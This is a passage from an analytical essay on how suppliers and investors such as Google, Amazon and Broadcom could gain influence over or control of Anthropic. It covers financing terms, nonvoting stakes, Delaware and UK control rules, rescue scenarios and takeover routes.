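Broadcom's agreement to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent on chips shows how this could happen at Anthropic. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* and the contract terms that Rijo describes suggest this sequence:

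1. Anthropic misses a payment or fails to meet certain other obligations.
2. A large part of the remaining rent may fall due immediately.
3. Anthropic may be unable to use the notes to pay it, so it would need cash just when cash was short.
4. Any notes it issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" would carry 13% interest instead of 9%.

The higher rate matters because Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. After five years, $1 billion of debt would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and about $1.90 billion at 13%. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

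Broadcom could then offer to waive the default if Anthropic ordered more of its chips or promised not to move to another designer. It probably wouldn't ask for a say in how Anthropic trains its models, since it sells chips and doesn't compete with Claude. Google and Amazon do compete with Claude, and they have some financial leverage. Google can postpone part of its promised financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon can recover its old loans by withholding money it owes Anthropic. Zinner also reports that each of them can waive its own ownership cap, so Google's 14.99% limit is no more binding than Amazon's 12% limit.

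A default looks remote for now. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing and the private sale alongside it raised well over $100 billion more. Together, that is several times the $69.8 billion in commitments due in the 12 months after September, but only a little over a quarter of the $895.4 billion in total commitments. Anthropic has to earn or borrow most of the rest, so its lenders could have much more influence if sales stopped growing.

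Broadcom would also take a risk by pressing Anthropic too hard. Anthropic will probably be its largest computing customer in 2027, and chips that Anthropic couldn't pay for would need another user. Broadcom carries part of that risk even when other companies lend the money. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion financing in which a new company will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom is supporting the equipment's later value up to the amount of the senior loans.

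Such arrangements bring in creditors that have no AI models to protect. These creditors would probably care only about getting paid, but they would have less reason than Broadcom to be patient with a customer in trouble.

### Information

An investor can influence a decision by hearing about it early. If Google learns of a plan while Anthropic is still discussing it, Google can object before Anthropic has signed contracts or told customers. The consultation rights that Google and Amazon held in 2024 could have given them this early warning.

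Technical work also gives the cloud companies information, often without any formal right to it. A cloud company has to know how much capacity Anthropic will need, and roughly when, before it can build a data centre. Amazon learns even more because Anthropic helps it develop its AI chips, and engineers can't design a chip around a model without learning something about how the model works. According to Lichtenberg, the prospectus warns that cloud companies may learn things about Anthropic's operations that help their competing efforts.

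Using that information to improve Gemini or match a price can change what Anthropic does, even though it isn't influence over Anthropic. A lab that expects a competitor to copy a feature has less reason to build it, or may keep it secret and give up some technical help. Anthropic also gains information, since its engineers learn about Amazon's chips and can use that knowledge when they negotiate for the next ones.

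The listing has probably reduced the value of the formal rights. Anthropic now publishes its results every quarter, and investors' contractual rights to information commonly end when a company lists. An investor that knows important unpublished facts about a listed company generally can't trade its shares until those facts are public. Amazon may need to sell shares to make room for converting its notes, so it has a reason to avoid learning such facts. The engineers will stay in contact as long as Anthropic uses the chips.

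### How a silent stake changes the owner's incentives

A silent financial interest is a share in another firm's profits that brings no say in its decisions. It can still reduce competition because it changes what the owner gains from competing. In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, Salop and O'Brien (2000) adapted the economic analysis of mergers between competitors to such stakes, treating financial interest and control separately.

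Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic at the listing. With that stake, it benefits from 13.4% of Anthropic's profit as well as its own. If Gemini takes $100 of profit from Claude, Google gains only $86.60 overall, because its Anthropic shares lose $13.40 in value. It likewise loses only $86.60 if the $100 moves the other way. Google therefore has slightly less reason to cut Gemini's price or improve it, even if it never speaks to Anthropic.

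The effect is smaller because most customers who leave Gemini won't go to Claude. Suppose Google raises the price of a Gemini subscription and loses 100 business customers, each worth $40 a month in profit. If 25 of them move to Claude and Anthropic also earns $40 on each, Google loses $4,000 a month, and its share of Anthropic's $1,000 gain is $134, about 3.4% of the loss. If Google owned all of Anthropic, it would recover the full $1,000. The stake matters more when the two products are close substitutes and Anthropic makes a large profit on each customer.

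A stake that brings control adds a different danger, because the owner can also make the other company compete less. Google would gain only 13.4 cents from each dollar of Anthropic's profit but all of each dollar of Gemini's. If Google controlled Claude's prices, it would profit from giving up as much as $746 of Claude's profit to gain $100 for Gemini ($100 ÷ 0.134).

| Google's position | Google's loss when $100 of profit moves from Gemini to Claude | Claude profit worth sacrificing for $100 at Gemini |
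|---|---|---|
| No stake | $100 | Google can't make this choice |
| 13.4%, no influence | $86.60 | Google can't make this choice |
| 13.4%, full control of Claude's prices | $86.60 | Up to $746 |
| Owns all of Anthropic | Nothing | Up to $100 |

A small stake with full control can therefore be worse for customers than a complete merger, since a full owner would bear the entire loss from damaging Claude. Few minority investors have anything like full control, and Anthropic's other shareholders could sue if someone ran the company for Google's benefit. But the comparison explains why removing an investor's votes is useful even though its silent interest remains. Without votes, Google can't use them to make decisions that serve its incentive to weaken Claude.

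Amazon's official stake is 14.6%, but its unconverted notes bring its share of any gain closer to 23.6%. It would therefore get back about $23.60 of each $100 that moved from its own Nova models to Claude. Nova is probably a less important competitor to Claude than Gemini is, so fewer customers are choosing between Nova and Claude.

The cloud companies' other income from Anthropic adds to the effect. If a customer drops Gemini but buys Claude through Google's marketplace, Google keeps a fee as well as its share of the profit. Google may also earn more by renting Anthropic extra machines, but only if Anthropic's spending rises above the minimum. Below that level, Anthropic pays Google the same amount for machines however well Claude sells.

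Google's stake may change its behaviour, but the effect on its pricing is probably small. Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends, so Google would gain through the share price, while the managers who set Gemini's prices are probably judged on Gemini's results. Alphabet has reported a $117 billion gain on its private stake, according to Lichtenberg, and senior executives will have noticed a gain that large. But Google also wants Gemini to win a market that could threaten its search business, and a 13.4% stake in Anthropic wouldn't make up for losing that market.

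Evidence from other industries doesn't settle the question either. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien and Waehrer, 2018) examined research claiming that companies compete less when the same investment funds own minority stakes in several of them, and found that the research's conclusions about minority shareholdings were not well established. An effect is more plausible in Google's case because Google sets Gemini's prices itself, so there is no need to assume that managers guess what a shareholder would like. That still doesn't show how large the effect is.

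### Research on influence through partnerships

*Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) argues that Google has moved from buying companies to investing in them, partly out of regulators' sight. It finds that Google invested in more than 2,500 companies in four years, many more than Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft combined. Google had also made more than 250 acquisitions, of which the European Commission had reviewed fewer than 2%. The paper therefore concludes that merger decisions greatly understate Google's importance.

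The figures show that merger authorities see little of Google's investing, but they are weaker evidence of influence. A count of investments gives a small stake in a new start-up the same weight as 13.4% of Anthropic. It also doesn't show whether a company needs Google or has plenty of other backers. Anthropic doesn't fit the argument well, because the CMA did examine Google's stake and found no material influence.

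*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) separates the types of relationship that *Google's Hidden Empire* groups together. It classifies funding as "investment", control as "ownership" and the supply of computing as "provision", and has a further category for one-sided dependency. Google's nonvoting stake in Anthropic would presumably count as investment and its cloud contract as provision.

This is a sensible way to avoid treating every shareholder as an owner. But each relationship gets exactly one label, and some of Google's power may come from how its sales and financing relationships with Anthropic interact, which separate labels would not show. Sales of Claude through Google's marketplace help Anthropic reach the revenue targets that govern part of Google's financing, so a drop in those sales could also give Google the right to delay its money. Anthropic has comfortably met the targets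 so far.

### What limits the pressure

A supplier's leverage depends partly on how much each side would lose from a dispute. The table compares Anthropic's average yearly commitments with each supplier's revenue and with Anthropic's own revenue, at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. The supplier figures come from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Supplier | Average commitment per year | Compared with Anthropic's revenue | Compared with the supplier's revenue |
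|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $16.5 billion | 24% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | $11.0 billion | 16% | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | $6.7 billion | 10% | 2.1% |
| Broadcom | $25 billion | 37% | 39% |

(Broadcom's figure spreads a $125.2 billion lease over five years. Deliveries start in 2027, when both companies' revenue should be higher.)

Anthropic and Broadcom need each other about equally, but the three cloud companies could lose Anthropic's business much more easily than Anthropic could replace their machines. Total revenue makes Amazon look less dependent on Anthropic than it is, because most of Amazon's sales come from retail. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of the future business customers have contracted with Amazon's cloud division.

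Amazon's investment also gives it a strong reason not to harm Anthropic. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion at the end of September. A 10% fall in their value would cost it almost $24 billion on paper, more than Anthropic has to pay it in two years. Cutting Anthropic off in a dispute would therefore be very expensive for Amazon. But the stake does little to discourage Amazon from giving another customer the first few weeks of access to a new chip, which would cost it much less.

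Competition among suppliers gives Anthropic more protection, because if one treats it badly, it can give the next contract to another. According to its prospectus, Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as "a single, fungible pool". In its Series H funding announcement, it reported agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity with Amazon and five with Google and Broadcom.

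The pool is only useful in an emergency if somebody has spare machines. Anthropic has the cash to outbid most customers for them, but it can't buy a faster way to finish a data centre at short notice. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that it also plans to set up its own data centres. That would make it less dependent on the companies it rents from, though it would still need a chip supplier.

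None of the evidence above shows Google or Amazon using these means to change a decision at Anthropic. The most direct check on whether they have is still the CMA's finding on Google, but it predates most of the current contracts, and there is no equivalent for Amazon. The prospectus's warnings are about what suppliers may do, and companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

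Microsoft restricted OpenAI through its supply of computing, but Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier for much of that time. OpenAI's experience is therefore a poor guide to what Amazon or Google could do to Anthropic now.

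## How such a stake could become control, and whether it stops other buyers

Amazon or Google could own most of Anthropic and still elect no directors if all the shares it held were nonvoting. A larger stake would therefore give either company control only if something else changed too, such as the votes attached to the shares or Anthropic's ability to pay its bills. Creeping control is control that a company gains in small steps, none of which looks like an acquisition.

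### Delaware's tests count votes

Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, has two rules that restrain powerful shareholders. Both are based on votes rather than shares, so a nonvoting stake can grow very large without triggering either.

When a company does business with a controlling stockholder, other stockholders can challenge the deal in court more easily, unless they or independent directors approved it. If Amazon controlled Anthropic, the computing contracts between them would be open to such lawsuits.

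Judges used to decide case by case who was a controlling stockholder. The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21*, which became law in March 2025, introduced a definition. According to the law firm Olshan, a stockholder now has to meet at least one of these tests:

- It has a majority of the votes.
- It has the right, by contract or otherwise, to appoint a majority of the directors.
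- It has at least one-third of the votes and also the power to exercise managerial authority over the company.

According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the voting tests count only stock that votes generally in the election of directors. Class N stock doesn't, so Amazon doesn't meet the tests with 14% of Anthropic and wouldn't with 60%. The founders' company seems to qualify because it has 50.1% of the general vote, and the trust seems to qualify because it chooses four of the seven directors.

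Even with votes, each supplier would struggle to reach one-third of the total alone. If the founders' share had expired, every Class N share had a vote and Amazon had converted all its notes, Amazon would have about 23.6% of the votes and Google about 12%. Together they would pass one-third, but under Delaware law their votes would be combined only if they had agreed to act as a group. To reach one-third alone, Amazon would have to buy about 1.4 billion more shares from other holders, for about $120 billion at the offer price.

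The older case law defined control more loosely. In 2018 a Delaware judge allowed Tesla shareholders to argue that Elon Musk controlled the company with about 22% of its stock. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock have argued that the new statute left some of the older law untouched, and Mirvis (2025), a corporate lawyer, wrote a sceptical reply. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the statute in February 2026 (Mondaq, 2026), but the case was about whether the statute was constitutional, so it probably didn't settle how broadly the statute defines control.

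The other rule, Section 203 of Delaware's corporation statute, is aimed at hostile buyers. Anyone who acquires 15% of a listed company's voting stock without the board's prior approval generally has to wait three years before merging with the company or buying a large part of its assets. The buyer can avoid the wait if the purchase that takes it past 15% leaves it with at least 85% of the voting stock, or if the board and the holders of two-thirds of the voting stock it doesn't own approve the merger or asset purchase. A company can opt out of the rule in its charter.

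Section 203 also counts voting stock that a holder has the right to acquire by converting other securities. It doesn't count Google's Class N stock, because Google can't convert that stock to Class A at will. Class N converts only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it. Even if the rule did count Class N, it would do little to restrain suppliers, since a board normally approves a sale of new stock to a business partner in advance.

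### How UK law adds up small steps

UK law is better suited to catching gradual gains in control. The CMA can review a move to a higher level of control. When an investor obtains control by stages, the CMA can also use Section 29 of the Enterprise Act to treat transactions within a two-year period as if they had all happened on the date of the last one. These can include a deal that gave the investor no influence at the time but was a step towards it.

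Suppose Google lifted its ownership cap in January 2027, gained a veto over Anthropic's budget that autumn and received votes for its shares in June 2028. The CMA could treat all three steps as a single merger that took place in June 2028, and its usual four months to act would start then. If Google had spread the same steps over five years, the CMA could combine only those that fell within a two-year period, though it could still ask whether the latest step had raised Google's level of control.

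Combining the steps doesn't help if the investor ends up with the same level of control as before, as Microsoft did after its 2023 investment in OpenAI. The levels are also hard to tell apart. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acknowledged in its OpenAI decision that no "bright line" separates material influence from de facto control, and Macfarlanes also treats the boundary as unclear. An investor could cross it without realising, and because UK merger filings are voluntary, the CMA would have to detect the change itself.

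The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires investors to notify the government before they pass 25% of the shares or votes in a business that does certain kinds of AI work in the UK. If Anthropic's work there qualifies, Amazon's 23.6% stake after full conversion would be just below that threshold.

### Lifting a cap or adding votes

Lifting an ownership cap is the easiest step, because Amazon and Google can each waive their own. Buying more nonvoting shares would not require a US merger filing. Other investors would probably learn about it from the companies' financial reports. The supplier would receive a larger part of Anthropic's profits but no more formal say in its decisions.

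Giving Amazon and Google votes would take more agreement. Anthropic's board would have to propose a charter amendment, and the founders would have to vote for it unless they were deadlocked. The trust's four directors could refuse to propose it. Amazon and Google would also have to file with US merger authorities before receiving their votes, so the authorities would know about the change in advance.

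Amazon and Google would gain little from getting votes while the founders' share exists. Each would get about 7% of the general vote, which elects only three directors. They would lose the filing exemption for nonvoting stock, and Amazon would find it harder to avoid the equity method in its accounts. The founders would have little reason to offer votes to suppliers that might not want them.

### When the founders leave or the trust loses its powers

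The founders' special share would expire only after at least five of the seven founders left the company that holds it. Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. Amazon and Google still could not vote in those elections unless they bought Class A stock or Anthropic amended its charter.

The trust would still choose the other four directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

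Both descriptions can be right, because the trust can act through the directors it chooses. According to loops, the charter in force in early October required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain events, including a transfer of a majority of the shares or of a sufficiently capable model. Advance notice would give the trust's directors time to object.

An outside shareholder would find it hard to remove the trust's powers. Under the same charter, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required large majorities of several classes of stock, even with the trust's consent. The founders and employees may find it easier, if Mowshowitz is right that together they can overrule the trust. KSL reports that the prospectus also includes plans for a time when the special share no longer exists, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". No competition authority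 would have to approve such a change, though a listed company must disclose amendments to its charter.

For Amazon to gain control this way, the founders would have to leave, the trust would have to lose its powers and Class N would have to gain voting rights. Even then, Amazon's 23.6% would be a majority of the votes cast only if the other shareholders cast fewer than about a third of theirs, and Google, with 12% of the votes, would have a strong incentive to vote.

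### A rescue after financial distress

A shortage of cash could change all of these terms at once, because it would give the founders and directors a strong reason to agree. Something like this happened in 2019 at WeWork, the office-rental company. Its founder, Adam Neumann, had held a majority of the votes through special shares. When the company's planned listing failed and it began to run out of money, its largest investor, the Japanese group SoftBank, arranged a rescue. Neumann left the board, and a SoftBank executive became chairman.

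SoftBank expected to own about 80% of WeWork after the rescue, yet it said it didn't control the company because it would not have a majority of the votes. The share terms supported that statement. But SoftBank had supplied the money that kept WeWork going, and one of its executives led the board, so its share of the votes was a poor measure of its practical influence.

If Anthropic's sales fell and it could not meet its minimum payments to Google or Amazon, one of them could offer to rescue it by postponing the payments in exchange for voting shares and a board seat. The directors would have to approve the deal, and the founders would have to support any charter amendment it required. Nasdaq normally requires a stockholder vote before a company sells a large block of new shares at a discount, but it can waive the vote if the delay would endanger the company.

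Most of this would probably have to be newly negotiated. According to Zinner, Google and AMD had at most $12.5 billion of promised financing left to provide after the listing, which would cover only a small part of a serious shortfall.

A veto over new financing can be especially powerful in a crisis. In 2018 a Delaware judge ruled against an investor that had used its vetoes to cut the software company Basho off from other financing and then imposed harsh terms for its own. The judge found that the investor had controlled Basho in that deal. Under the 2025 definition, an investor in the same position might escape that finding if it had less than one-third of the votes.

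Bankruptcy could remove the nonvoting barrier. A US reorganisation plan can cancel a company's existing shares and give new ones to its creditors. Section 1123 of the Bankruptcy Code also requires the reorganised company's charter to prohibit new nonvoting stock. If Anthropic abandoned its computing contracts, Google and Amazon could claim damages and might become two of its largest creditors. They could then receive voting shares in a company that no longer had a founders' share or a trust with special rights.

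The bankruptcy court would have to approve the plan, and merger authorities could review what each creditor received. But authorities are more willing to accept a purchase by a competitor if the target would otherwise close and no less harmful buyer is available. A supplier that competes with Anthropic would therefore be most likely to win approval when Anthropic was financially weakest.

A rescue of any kind is a remote possibility while Anthropic has so much cash.

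### Taking the staff and technology instead

A company can get much of what it wants from a lab without buying shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection AI, maker of the chatbot Pi, including two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes several agreements that went with the job offers. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring, increased the credit available to Inflection, and lent some of the staff back for technical support. The CMA redacted the amounts, but press reports put the main payments at about $650 million.

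Inflection stayed independent and turned to business customers under a new chief executive. Microsoft told the regulator that it had not wanted to buy the whole company because it already had its own chatbot and had no use for Pi's users or brand.

The CMA still had to decide whether this was a merger, which under UK law depends on whether two "enterprises" have come under common control. An enterprise can be part of a business's activities and need not be a company. The CMA looked for continuity between the team's work at Inflection and what it would do at Microsoft. It found that the staff's knowledge, together with the licence, let them carry on Inflection's plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. It added that hiring a team with relevant knowledge, "even without further assets", may be enough for it to review a deal.

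Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was too old for the CMA to review, but it helped bring the Inflection deal within the CMA's powers. For the share-of-supply test, the CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share because Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI. Using website visits in February 2024, it found a combined UK share of chatbots above the required 25%, to which Inflection's Pi added less than five percentage points. Microsoft's own chatbot would probably not have reached 25% without ChatGPT.

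The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had few users, and rivals could easily copy its features, including its emphasis on emotional intelligence. The CMA couldn't clear a similar deal for Anthropic's staff on the same grounds, since Claude is one of the leading models.

US filing rules are less likely to catch such a deal in advance. Neither hiring people nor taking a non-exclusive licence normally requires a merger filing. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly began looking into the Inflection deal only after Microsoft had announced it.

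In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a nonvoting 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's own AI work. Some of Scale's large customers, which competed with Meta, then cut back their business with Scale even though the stake carried no votes.

A deal like this would be much harder at Anthropic. Inflection had about 70 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, many of whom own valuable stock. Employees could leave without the board's permission, but a licence to Claude would need the company's agreement. The risk of such a deal would be greatest after a dispute in which the staff sided with their managers against the trust.

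OpenAI came close to that in November 2023, when most of its staff threatened to move to Microsoft. Fried and Reiter argue, in a paper reported by Fortune (2026), that the directors who dismissed Sam Altman harmed investors and undermined the mission they were supposed to protect. Whether or not they were right to dismiss him, their power to appoint and remove people gave them little control if the staff would leave. Anthropic's trust would have the same problem if Anthropic's staff were willing to leave.

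### Which routes are most plausible

The routes below run from the most to the least likely to end in a supplier's control of Anthropic or its main capabilities.

| Route | Who would have to agree | Who would see it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | The board and usually the founders, or a bankruptcy court | Merger authorities, and the court in a bankruptcy | Possible control of the whole company |
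| Hiring the staff | The staff, and the board for a licence | The CMA; US agencies perhaps only afterwards | Control of the lab's abilities, but not of the company |
| Founders and trust lose power | Founders and employees, and a future board if Class N is to get votes | Investors, and US agencies before the votes took effect | A large minority of the votes |
| Charter amendment alone | The board and the founders | US agencies, in advance | About 7% of the general vote each |
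| Lifting a cap | The supplier alone | Investors, through company reports | More profit but no votes |

A rescue ranks first, although it is unlikely soon, because it is the only way a supplier could plausibly get the whole company. Hiring the staff has worked at smaller labs, and Microsoft made a serious offer to OpenAI's employees in 2023. The end of the founders' share would probably take many years, and a supplier would still depend on two other changes. Amazon will quite likely lift its cap at some point, but this ranks last because it wouldn't bring control.

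### A hostile purchase by someone else

An outsider can't take over Anthropic by buying its shares on the market, but the suppliers' stakes are not the reason. Buying all of the roughly 8.7 billion Class A shares, including the founders', would cost about $720 billion at the offer price and give the buyer only 49.9% of the general vote.

If the founders' share expired, the suppliers' nonvoting stock would make a hostile takeover cheaper. A buyer would need just over half of the Class A shares, worth about $360 billion at the offer price. If Class N stock also had votes, the buyer would need about 6.7 billion shares, worth about $555 billion. These figures exclude the premium a buyer normally pays.

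The buyer could still replace only the directors the trust doesn't choose. If the board opposed the purchase, the buyer would also face the three-year wait under Section 203, unless Anthropic had opted out. While the founders' share exists, the whole of Class A has only 49.9% of the vote, so a holder would probably need about 30% of the Class A stock to reach Section 203's 15% threshold.

### Elon Musk's bid for OpenAI

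In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a competitor, xAI, which was part of the group. Altman publicly rejected the offer the same day, and the nonprofit's board rejected it unanimously four days later.

The group could not bypass the directors by buying shares directly from shareholders, as a buyer of an ordinary company might, because a nonprofit has no shareholders. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission and did not have to accept the highest price. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no vote on the offer and no director on the board, so its stake played no formal part in stopping the bid.

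The offer is a limited test because it may not have been meant to succeed. Musk's lawyers said the group would withdraw it if OpenAI dropped its plan to become an ordinary for-profit company, and OpenAI later called the offer a sham in court. The offer did put a public price on the nonprofit's position while OpenAI was deciding how much to give the nonprofit in the restructuring. The nonprofit eventually received shares worth about $130 billion and kept control.

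### An agreed merger

A merger that Anthropic's leaders wanted would be much easier. The board would have to approve it. Amazon and Google would have no vote, and the founders' share could supply the stockholder majority unless the charter required more.

Amazon and Google would also have a strong financial reason to welcome a high bid. A bid 30% above the offer price would be worth about $87 billion more to Amazon, including its notes, and $44 billion more to Google. Either company might still prefer to keep Claude away from a particular competitor, but its shares alone would not let it do so.

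Contracts could be a more serious obstacle. Loan and supply agreements often let the other party demand repayment or cancel if a company changes hands. If Google or Amazon has such a right, it could use that right to bargain with the buyer. A right to consent to mergers would be even stronger.

Anthropic's spending commitments would deter many buyers even without a veto, because a buyer would take over the minimum payments to Google and Amazon. If Microsoft bought Anthropic, for example, it would be paying its two main cloud competitors for years. Microsoft would also need Google's cooperation for future chips, unless it moved Claude to other machines.

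Any agreed sale would also need clearance from merger authorities. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, and few companies could pay that much, even in shares. Most companies that could afford it already sell AI models, cloud computing or chips, so authorities would examine the deal closely.

Microsoft has more formal power to obstruct a merger at OpenAI, because its shares appear to carry votes on mergers. If it had 23% of the votes and opposed a deal, the buyer would need about 65% of the remaining votes to reach a majority of all shares. That would be difficult but possible, and the OpenAI Foundation would still have to approve the deal.

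Microsoft's licence may discourage buyers more than its votes do. It lets Microsoft use OpenAI's technology through 2032, so another company could buy all of OpenAI and still have to share its most valuable asset with a competitor. The licence would have this effect even if Microsoft sold all its shares.

### Selling the strategic stake

After any post-listing restrictions on sales ended, Amazon could sell its whole block to one buyer, but that buyer would get only about 9% of the general vote. A buyer of both Amazon's and Google's blocks would have close to 15%, the threshold at which Section 203 starts to apply.

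After the founders' share expired, Amazon's block alone would probably take a buyer past that point. Without the board's advance approval, the buyer would have to wait three years to merge, but the rule wouldn't prevent it from owning or voting the shares.

Amazon could refuse to sell its nonvoting shares, but that would hardly stop a takeover, because a buyer doesn't need them to win a vote. An agreed merger is the only plausible way for an outside buyer to gain control of Anthropic today. A sale of Amazon's or Google's block is more likely but would leave the buyer in the minority, and a hostile purchase can't succeed while the founders stay united.
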